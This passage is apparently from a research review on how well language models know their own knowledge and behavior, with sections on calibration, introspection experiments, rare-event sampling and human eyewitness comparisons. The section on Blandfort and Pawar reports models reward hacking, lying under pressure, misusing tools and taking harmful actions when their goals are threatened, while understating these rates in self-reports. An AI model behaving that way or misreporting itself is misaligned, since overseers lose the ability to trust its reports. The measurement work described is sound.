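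All five small models improved, reaching d′ values between 0.89 and 1.02. The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, in which the model was told to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. With that prompt, Qwen2.5 3B's choice to answer or decline matched its knowledge on 78% of questions after training, up from 60%.

Park and colleagues tested whether the models had only learned to say "yes" to familiar subjects. They taught a smaller Qwen model half of a set of facts about fictional events, then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model was drawing on its own memory.

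Their other figures make this result look weak. The trained model got 51.09% of the fictional questions right, and its self-reports were correct on 48.97%, barely more than the 48.91% it would have achieved by always saying "no". A positive d′ is compatible with those figures only if the model said "yes" to almost none of the questions, so the value of 0.65 must depend on very few answers. The self-reports also aren't much use for deciding whether to believe the model, because it denies knowing nearly everything it has just learned.

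### Comparing a model's confidence with another model's

A model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones even if the model knows nothing about itself. It might correctly rate a question about a famous battle as easy and one about a minor treaty as hard, because most models know the battle and few know the treaty. The important control is to check whether another model's confidence predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model's own confidence does. If it does, the first model has shown no privileged access, meaning information about itself that an equally informed outside observer lacks.

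Moran and Whiting (2026) ran this control in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, using questions from six benchmarks and 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before attempting each question, every model said whether it could answer it. Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models on the questions where one said "yes" and the other said "no". If the models knew their own strengths, the one that said "yes" should have done better on those questions.

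The models' confidence hardly ever matched their performance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average was 0.037 for general-knowledge questions and 0.025 for a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Even these small values are partly an artifact, because a strong model that often says "yes" will tend to beat a weak one that often says "no", even if neither knows anything about the particular question. Among models with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on five of the six benchmarks.

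The exception was a set of mathematics problems, where the average was 0.072. When asked whether they could solve these problems, models with reasoning training solved many of them. That is a sensible way to find out, but it isn't evidence that a model can judge its ability before trying. The effect appeared mostly in pairs where only one model had reasoning training.

Moran and Whiting also picked a typical model for each benchmark and asked it 20 times whether it could answer each question. They compared the share of "yes" answers with the average judgment of all the models, each asked once. The table shows how well each predicted the typical model's right and wrong answers, as an area under the curve:

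| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | All models' average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Exams in many subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific code | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

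The average was better in six of the seven rows and practically tied in the other. Combining many answers gives it an advantage, so the table doesn't show that any single outside model would do as well. The comparison of pairs is the better evidence on that point. Both comparisons use yes-or-no answers, which could miss small differences in confidence, and neither includes the strongest models of late 2026.

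An earlier experiment with direct training reached a similar result. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each to predict which exam questions it and the other model got right. Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the answers and could spot Llama's mistakes. Hiding the answers from both models removed that advantage, but the experiment still found little sign of special self-knowledge.

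The strongest evidence that models have some privileged access to what they know comes from their internal activity. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a model's errors from either its own internal activity or another model's while reading the question. Across all questions, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. But the three small models in the study were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so what predicted one model's errors would usually predict another's. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activity predicted its errors about 5% better than the other model's did. In mathematics, it had no consistent advantage.

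This result is compatible with Moran and Whiting's, because a model can contain information about its memory and fail to use it when stating its confidence. In their study, a simple formula based on features of the question and counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning predicted errors better than the model's own verdict on three of the six benchmarks. On legal questions, the formula scored 0.788 and Gemini Flash's own confidence scored 0.474. A tester who can read the reasoning should therefore consider the doubts expressed there as well as the final "yes" or "no".

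Models seem to judge what they know partly by how famous the subject is. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models typically rated their confidence at 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was slightly higher when the model knew the particular fact, but knowing it explained only about 2% of the variation. Judging by fame should work worst for little-known facts about famous subjects. The singleton rate is limited in a similar way, because it estimates how many facts of some type a model never saw but not whether the model can recognize which ones.

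Confidence that reflects only general difficulty can still help a user decide whether to check an answer, but it is a poor way to choose between two models that disagree. If one reports 90% confidence and the other 70%, the difference may come entirely from how each model tends to use the scale. To test whether a model's confidence reflects more than general difficulty, a tester can collect both models' confidence on the same questions and calculate how well each predicts the first model's errors. The questions that only one model gets right are the most informative, so the tester should report them separately.

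### When too few answers are right to begin with

Even perfect discrimination can't make a model reliable if it hardly ever gets the right answer. *One Score, Two Decisions* tests this on rare diseases, where a system suggests diagnoses from a list of a patient's symptoms and has to decide when a doctor should take its first suggestion seriously. If the system is right in a fraction p of all cases and endorses its answer in a fraction c of them, then the accuracy of the endorsed answers can't exceed

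min(1, p / c)

Suppose the first suggestion is right for 46 of 1,000 patients, and the system endorses the 100 suggestions with the highest confidence scores. Even if all 46 right answers are among those 100, only 46% of the endorsed answers will be right, and better confidence scores can't raise that figure because there are no more right answers to find.

For diseases that affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, some of the models had the following limits:

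| Model | First suggestion right | Highest possible accuracy when endorsing 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.6% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 46% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 7.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 22.4% | 100% |

None of the eight small open-weight models in the study's main group could reach 50%. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had a type 2 area of 0.90, which would look excellent in a test of self-knowledge, but its limit was 43%. Stated confidence was often too coarse to come near the limit. Llama-3.1-8B gave its top confidence so often that 92% of cases passed even the most selective cutoff, and only 5% of those were right. A tester should therefore calculate p / c before trying to improve the confidence score. The limit isn't an obstacle for the larger models, but their confidence may still fail to pick out the right cases.

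Once enough answers are right, the best score depends on the decision. Diagnostic tools that rank a fixed list of diseases give each one a score, which the study splits into two parts:

s(d | x) = b(x) + r(d | x)

Here b(x) is the part of the score that is the same for every disease for patient x, and r(d | x) is how well disease d fits compared with the others. A patient with many symptoms may get high scores for every disease. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes b(x) and leaves the difference in r between the two leading diseases.

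The gap worked much better for judging whether the first suggestion was right. Exomiser, a tool clinicians use, was right in 13.3% of these cases when given only the patients' symptoms, but in 29.0% of the 10% of cases with the largest gap. Its top score could not be used this way, because so many cases tied for the highest value that no cutoff could pick out 10% of them.

But the gap can be the wrong signal for deciding whether the list contains a right answer. The study tested this with a system that searches scientific abstracts, after removing the relevant ones for some searches. The gap was the worst of three signals, with areas of 0.647 to 0.696, compared with 0.696 to 0.738 for the others. If every abstract fits badly, one may still be well ahead of the rest, and the subtraction removes the shared level that would reveal the poor fit.

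The study also proves that nobody can tell from the scores alone whether switching from the top score to the gap will help. The switch can help one system and harm another even when both produce identical scores and have the same overall accuracy. Choosing a signal therefore requires cases with known answers, which are scarce for rare diseases. Certifying that 80% of endorsed diagnoses are right when the system endorses a tenth of cases would take about 26,600 patients with very rare diseases, but the whole collection had 4,780.

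An abstention rule can also exclude people the system could have helped. The study's ranking tool abstained for all 217 patients with only one or two recorded symptoms, because the gap tends to grow with the number of symptoms. Its first suggestion was still right for 19.4% of them, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven symptoms.

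## Asking a model how often it does something itself

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models did various things and compared those rates with the ones the models predicted for themselves.

### Predicted and measured rates

The nine evaluations cover demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, exam accuracy, sycophancy (giving up a right answer when the user disagrees), reward hacking (picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points), breaking an airline's rules as a customer-service agent, passing customers to a human, lying under pressure, and harmful actions when the model's goals are threatened. Six of the twelve model entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are three stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

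Each evaluation covers several situations, each with its own rate. In the sycophancy test, a situation is an exam subject, and the rate is the share of the model's right answers in that subject that it abandons. The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations. A high correlation means the model predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it abandons a larger share of its right answers, though all its predictions may still be too low.

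| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
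| The model, shown the same items but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves from the same items | 0.35 |
| Other models' average measured behavior | 0.53 |

Giving the model more information improved its predictions, but asking it about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. A model's predictions based on the exact items also matched other models' behavior (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe how AI assistants generally behave, which they could have learned from text about them.

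The 0.53 is not a fair target for every evaluation. Models tend to do poorly on the same exam subjects, so other models' results predict a model's accuracy very well (0.83), and its own predictions can add almost nothing. The airline-rules test is more informative because about 97% of the reliable variation there was specific to the model. Other models' behavior did not predict it (−0.09), but the model's own predictions from the test items reached only 0.11. That test had just seven situations, and the models saw only the start of each conversation, so they also had to predict how a long exchange would go.

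Chance errors in the measured rates limit every correlation in the table. If a model's true rate in a subject is 30% and the test has 20 questions, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%, so even a perfect predictor would fall short of a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar call the highest correlation it could achieve the noise ceiling. They estimated it by simulating pairs of repeat measurements, calculating how well the two agreed, and taking the square root. For example, an agreement of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8. A correlation of 0.24 would then be 30% of the ceiling. In the typical case, predictions from the exact items reached 27% of the ceiling, and other models' average behavior reached 69%.

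### What an answer of 0% means

Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% when asked how often it would abandon a right answer under pushback, and also when asked how often a capable AI assistant would. Its answer about itself was 0% for every subject, so it gave no indication of where the model was more likely to abandon right answers. Other models' measured rates did give some indication, with a correlation of 0.37.

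An answer of 0% often seems to be a policy ("I would not") rather than an estimate of frequency. In a comparison of wordings on the six smaller models, 72% of answers to "would you" questions were exactly zero. Changing only the subject of the question to AI agents in general reduced this to 49%.

On the test of misuse under pressure, every model denied that it would misuse the tools. This was correct for GPT-5.5, which never did so in the final test, but the models that did misuse tools did so about 42% of the time on average. The prompt also asked for whole percentages, so the answers could not express rates far below 1%.

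Models also gave lower estimates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. This table shows the models' average error, in percentage points, when they worked from a description of the situation. Negative numbers are underestimates.

| Behavior | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up right answers | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
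| Breaking the airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Harmful actions when its goals are threatened | −33 | −17 |

Answers about the model itself were 15 points lower on average (95% interval 11 to 19). On exam accuracy, where a high rate looks good, they were 7 points higher. The answers therefore seem to shift in whichever direction makes the model look better, although Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results.

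Asking about AI agents in general removes much of this bias, but it doesn't make the typical estimate more accurate. Across all nine evaluations, the average size of the error was 25 points for questions about the model itself and 27 for questions about agents in general. In the reward-hacking row, for example, the flattering answer about the model itself was nearly right, while the answer about agents in general was 31 points too high.

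The models might have known their rates and concealed them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The model reports only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, and the tester compares the average count with and without the sensitive item. The difference gives the rate without requiring an admission. The estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behavior in the six smaller models, so the technique revealed no hidden knowledge. The models could still have concealed their rates by misreporting the counts.

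The stronger models' self-reports were no more accurate on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The difference in correlation was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. The study also predates the newest models of late 2026.

A more basic limitation for rare behaviors is that the study leaves out cases where a model never showed the behavior, because a correlation requires rates that vary. GPT-5.5, for example, took no harmful action in 480 runs of the scenarios that threatened its goals, which is compatible with any average rate below about 0.6%. The study therefore shows that models are poor at reporting fairly common behaviors. It doesn't test whether they can distinguish a 1-in-1,000 behavior from a 1-in-a-million one, though their poor results on the easier task give little reason to expect that they can.

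### A questionnaire for 25 models

Blandfort and Pawar's correlations compare situations within one model. Someone choosing between models wants to compare the models themselves, for example to find out which is more cautious. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests whether self-reports can be used for that comparison.

Earlier studies had mostly given models personality questionnaires written for people, which could explain why those studies failed. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to each model 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits. The models also responded to 20 ordinary prompts, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses.

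| Trait | Correlation between self-report and human ratings |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.40 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 |
| Deference | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 |

The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings limited the highest possible correlations to between 0.55 and 0.78, still far above that average. Guardedness is the most telling failure because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. Even the result for verbosity is uncertain, since its interval includes zero and self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

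The models answered very consistently when Contreras repeated the questionnaire, so a tester could mistake consistency for accuracy. The results also depended on the question format. The models' ranking on scenarios with four possible responses was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same tendencies (correlation −0.07).

Using other language models to check the self-reports can be misleading too. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three AI judges, but only at 0.18 with human ratings. A tester who used only AI judges would have thought this self-report was fairly good. With only 25 models, the difference is weak evidence that the models and the AI judges share a bias, but it is a reason to have people rate some of the responses.

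### Do models have privileged access to their own behavior?

The best evidence that models know something special about themselves comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models much narrower questions, each about a single response to a single prompt. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount". If it would respond with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

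Before special training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and GPT-4o on the same kind of examples of Llama's behavior. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2%.

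Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally computing the start of its response and then identifying the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the name of a story's main character. The models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time.

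The main objection is that similarity alone could give a model this advantage in predicting itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, even if neither examines its own workings. It also found that models predict similar models better in general, and predict themselves no better than this similarity would explain. The changed-behavior experiment doesn't answer the objection, because the altered GPT-4o is still more similar to itself than to its earlier version.

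Jack Lindsey of Anthropic replies in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that a model may predict itself well because it has access to its learned concepts, which no other model shares exactly. If so, similarity between models explains how privileged access works rather than ruling it out. But Lindsey agrees that the experiments don't show that a model is aware of its own processing.

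Two later studies found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting or explaining their own behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a response. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two variables. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and each other, and each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also had Llama and Qwen models explain each other's behavior. Success depended at least as much on the explaining model's general ability as on whether the behavior was its own.

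Some evidence for privileged access comes from studies of explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. The other models did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its decision helps an outside model predict its other decisions. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. Some of that advantage could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which produce none, had an advantage too.

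The negative results from small models leave open whether larger ones have privileged access, but even the positive results don't show that a model knows how often it does something. Blandfort and Pawar suggest how a model could have privileged access without knowing its own rates. A model computes the start of its response while reading the prompt, so training could teach it to report some of that computation, but its rate of caving across thousands of conversations isn't part of any single computation. They also trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models got better at the predictions they had practiced, but the improvement didn't carry over broadly. The training also changed their behavior, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before the training.

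Even if a model could predict its individual responses well, its predictions would be a poor way to measure a rare behavior. Suppose a model does something for 1 prompt in 10,000. A tester shows it a million prompts and asks whether it would do that thing for each one. The model correctly answers "yes" for 90 of the 100 prompts where it would, and wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of the rest. That adds 9,999 false reports, so the tester would estimate a rate of about 1 in 99, which is about a hundred times too high.

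In Lindsey's own experiments, the researcher instead adds a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity, then asks whether the model detects an injected "thought". The prompt doesn't reveal whether there was an injection, so the model has to use information from its internal state to tell. Claude models sometimes detected the injection, with few false alarms.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that point but question what the models detected. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt itself told the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection in these trials too. They also couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart when "manipulated by text" was one of the options. The models may only have noticed that something was unusual.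 However, Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, and they don't claim that models are incapable of introspection. Even a model that detected every injection might not know how often it abandons a correct answer.

### Counting the behavior directly

A tester who can run the model can measure its behavior instead of asking the model about it. For example, a model might give the odds of being struck by lightning when someone asks for the odds of dying from it. To find out how often this happens, the tester can collect questions that people ask about lightning deaths, run the model on them with the same settings that users have, and count the answers with this mistake.

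If there are k mistakes in n runs, the Wilson interval, which Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use for direct sampling, gives a range for the true rate:

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Three mistakes in 30,000 runs give an estimate of 1 in 10,000 and an interval from about 1 in 29,000 to 1 in 3,400.

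Marking has to be very accurate. If an automatic marker wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good responses, it will flag about 30 of them in this test, along with the three real mistakes. Someone therefore has to read every flagged response and a sample of the others to look for mistakes the marker missed.

Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that drawing n samples directly is uninformative when the rate is far below 1/n, because the count is almost always zero.

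### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because the tester deliberately picks inputs that are more likely to produce the behavior, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. Each occurrence of the behavior counts as

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. An input that is 500 times as common in the test as in ordinary use counts as 1/500 of an occurrence. The estimate is correct on average if the test can include every input that might produce the behavior.

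Suppose that 1 in 1,000 questions about lightning deaths quotes the old National Weather Service figure for being struck. The model makes the mistake on 5% of those questions and on 1 in 100,000 of the others. Its overall rate is 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 16,700, but the tester doesn't know this. A direct test with 10,000 questions would find no mistakes 55% of the time. Instead, the tester makes half of the 10,000 questions quote the old figure:

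| | Questions quoting the old figure | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share in ordinary use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each mistake | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Questions in the test | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Typical number of mistakes | 250 | 0 |
| Weighted mistakes | 0.5 | 0 |

The estimate is 0.5 / 10,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is close to the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 4.2 million questions to find 250 mistakes.

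The estimate is a little low because it misses the mistakes on other questions. About one test in twenty will include such a mistake, and its large weight will raise the estimate to 1 in 4,000. These occasional high results make the method correct on average, but a tester who runs the test once will usually get 1 in 20,000 and see no sign of the missing mistakes. Even if the model makes no mistakes on 5,000 other questions, its mistake rate on such questions could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000, which is 12 times the whole estimate, so the test can't rule out that unknown causes matter more than the known cause it measures precisely.

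Setting the weights also requires knowing how often people ask each kind of question. A developer can estimate this from its records, but an outside tester may have to guess. If the tester assumes that 1 in 1,000 questions quote the old figure when 3 in 1,000 do, the estimate will be about three times too low.

### Tests on language models

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling by estimating how often random text makes a very small model produce a particular token, the kind of task Parulekar and Liu later used for their scoring rule. The probabilities were again at most 1 in 100,000, and each method had only 65,536 runs. Both importance-sampling methods gave more weight to inputs that made the target token more likely, and they were more accurate than two alternatives that extrapolated from the model's internal activity.

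The better of those alternatives splits the internal activity from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu argue that they often aren't, and that the method mainly overestimates the probability of rare events as a result.

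Extrapolation can still be better when the inputs that produce an event are nearly impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that looks random. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the codes as random makes it easy to estimate how likely that code is.

Another approach divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. Parulekar and Liu write its probability as a product of conditional probabilities, each the chance that a run reaches a higher score given that it reached the previous one. For example, nine steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each make an event with a probability of 1 in a billion. With 1,000 independent samples at each step, the relative standard error would be about 9.5% for each step's estimate and about 28% for the final estimate. That takes 9,000 samples instead of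 billions. In practice, samples at later steps usually build on earlier ones, so the error is larger.

Most behaviors that people care about involve whole responses, not single tokens. Dorman and colleagues studied how often a model trained on simple children's stories writes one that is very hard to read. They repeatedly rewrote the later part of a story, accepted changes by a rule that favored unusual readability scores, and then reweighted the results. Their model has only 8 million parameters, and they expect applying such methods to commercial models to take much more work. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) let the original model write several responses and periodically move more of the sampling budget to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to lead to the event. They report that this is more efficient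 than direct sampling on both small and large models.

A developer also has to estimate how a model will behave on far more prompts than it can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of a behavior for each prompt in a test set, then extrapolates how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. The forecast relies on the test prompts resembling future ones and on the trend continuing beyond the test. If users start asking a new kind of question, the developer needs to measure the behavior again.

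## Comparing a model's errors with those of human witnesses

A tester can run a model a million times and count its mistakes, but a witness can't see the same crime again. Psychologists have instead spent decades studying the mistakes people in general make when they report what they saw, estimate how common something is or say how sure they are. Most readers know some of the results, such as that an honest witness can be mistaken, and may judge a model's answers by the same standards.

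We found no study that tests models and eyewitnesses on the same rare events. Researchers have given people and models the same tests of confidence, but those tests covered trivia, sketches and football games. For frequency, suggestion and the causes of error, this section mostly compares experiments on people with separate experiments on models. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025.

### Estimating how many people die of something

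In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), the best-known study of how people judge rare causes of death, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students in Oregon how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. To give a sense of scale, they told one group that car accidents kill 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution kills 1,000. The table gives each group's average on a power-of-ten scale.

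| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, group given car accidents | Estimate, group given electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The two groups' estimates are much too close together. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the groups put the ratio at about 68 and 244. They mostly overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, although both were within a factor of two for lightning. Individuals did far worse than these averages suggest. When other students judged how many times more common one cause was than another, the median student was off by a factor of 22.5.

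The reference figure also shifted the answers. The group that heard the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues warned people about the likely sources of bias, but the warning didn't help them correct for it.

They also concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as murder, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes, and they suspected that newspapers were partly to blame. This became a textbook finding, but it hasn't held up well. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalyzed the original data along with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. Media coverage was biased toward dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates were biased that way only in the 1978 data, and the combined evidence was against any such bias in the estimates. Further analyses suggest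 that people rely more on deaths among those they know than on deaths in the media.

This result is compatible with the finding that people's estimates are too close together. Pachur compared the rank order of the causes, and squeezing every estimate toward the middle doesn't change their order.

People also treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had some people read the odds of a gamble and others learn them by trying it repeatedly. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while the others chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. One reason is that small samples often miss rare events. Someone who drives a road 200 times, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a rockfall each time, has an 82% chance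 of never seeing one.

A language model learns about deaths only from descriptions, so it lacks the human safeguard that Pachur describes, which is to give more weight to cases from one's own life. For people, the deaths of relatives can balance the murders in the news. A model won't necessarily overestimate rare events, though, because its training text includes official death counts as well as news stories, and the gambling experiment measured choices rather than estimates.

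A language model has direct access only to text. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people were also much better at judging how common words are than how common causes of death are. The correlation between judged and true ratios was 0.90 for words and 0.69 for causes of death. They suggest that people see far more examples of words, and that the examples of death they see are a biased sample. By the same reasoning, a model could be excellent at judging how often writers use the word "lightning" but poor at judging how often lightning kills people.

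The evidence on models is too patchy to say whether their estimates are compressed in the same way. The models Hobor and colleagues tested underestimated common health conditions, much as the students underestimated stroke, but the questions were about how many people have a condition, not how many die of it. A tester could easily compare models and people directly by updating the death counts for the 41 causes and giving both groups the same list and reference figure. Changing that figure for half of the runs would show whether a number in the prompt shifts a model's estimates as it shifted the students'.

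### When a confident witness is right

Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that a witness's first identification is usually right if the witness is highly confident and the police run the lineup properly. This contradicts what many psychologists long told courts, that a witness's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A proper lineup contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out. The officer in charge doesn't know who the suspect is and warns the witness that the culprit may be absent, and someone records the witness's confidence immediately. Confidence in court months later is much weaker evidence, because the witness may since have heard that the police agreed with the choice.

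Critics dispute how far courts can rely on a witness's confidence. Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019) object that accuracy averaged over many witnesses can be a poor guide to an individual witness's accuracy. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Convicting with confidence?*, warn against relying too heavily on confidence because real lineups often fall short of the ideal.

The accuracy of confident witnesses also depends on how often the suspect is guilty. Suppose 40% of witnesses confidently pick the suspect when he is guilty, and 1% do so when he is innocent. If half of all suspects in lineups are guilty, about 98% of the confident identifications are right. If only 1 in 20 is guilty, the figure falls to 68%, although the witnesses are just as good.

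The nearest equivalent for a model is the confidence it states in a new conversation, before the user has reacted to its answer. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models on the same kind of yes-or-no reasoning questions, though the comparison with lineups is indirect. A program generated the questions, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. People got 66% right and were 70% confident on average. The five models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points, although the better ones were about as accurate as the people.

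When completely sure, people and the better models were about equally reliable. People were right on 81% of the answers they rated at 100% confidence, and the three best models were right on 80% to 86%. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy, compared with only about 5 points for people. An answer that one of these models rated at 90% was therefore right only about 55% to 61% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Answers that people rated as pure guesses were right 54% of the time.

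Sun and colleagues explain this by arguing that people can notice gaps in their knowledge that models can't. A person may recognize a name as a Roman emperor's and realize that they know little Roman history, whereas a model, they argue, has no record of what its training left out. The claim about models is probably too strong, since earlier experiments show that models have some information about which questions they can answer. The steep drop also helps discrimination, even though it hurts calibration.

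### Hard questions, easy questions and looking back

People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. This can happen without vanity or a wish to impress, because confidence may fall less than accuracy as questions get harder. For example, someone whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% while their confidence falls from 85% to 70% is underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones.

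Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in 11 models. They tested no people, so this comparison is indirect. In their most useful test, a model guesses the age at which someone will die, given the person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It then gives its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability for any guess, so researchers can make the question harder without changing its subject.

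For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they were underconfident, at 80.5% against 92.0%. The averages hide a large difference between two types of model:

| Models | Average confidence | Average true probability | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.94 |
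| Six chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.48 |

The reasoning models were almost perfectly calibrated on average, so the human pattern is not necessarily a permanent feature of language models. Memorization may have contributed to this result, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues also found overconfidence on other tasks, including logic puzzles.

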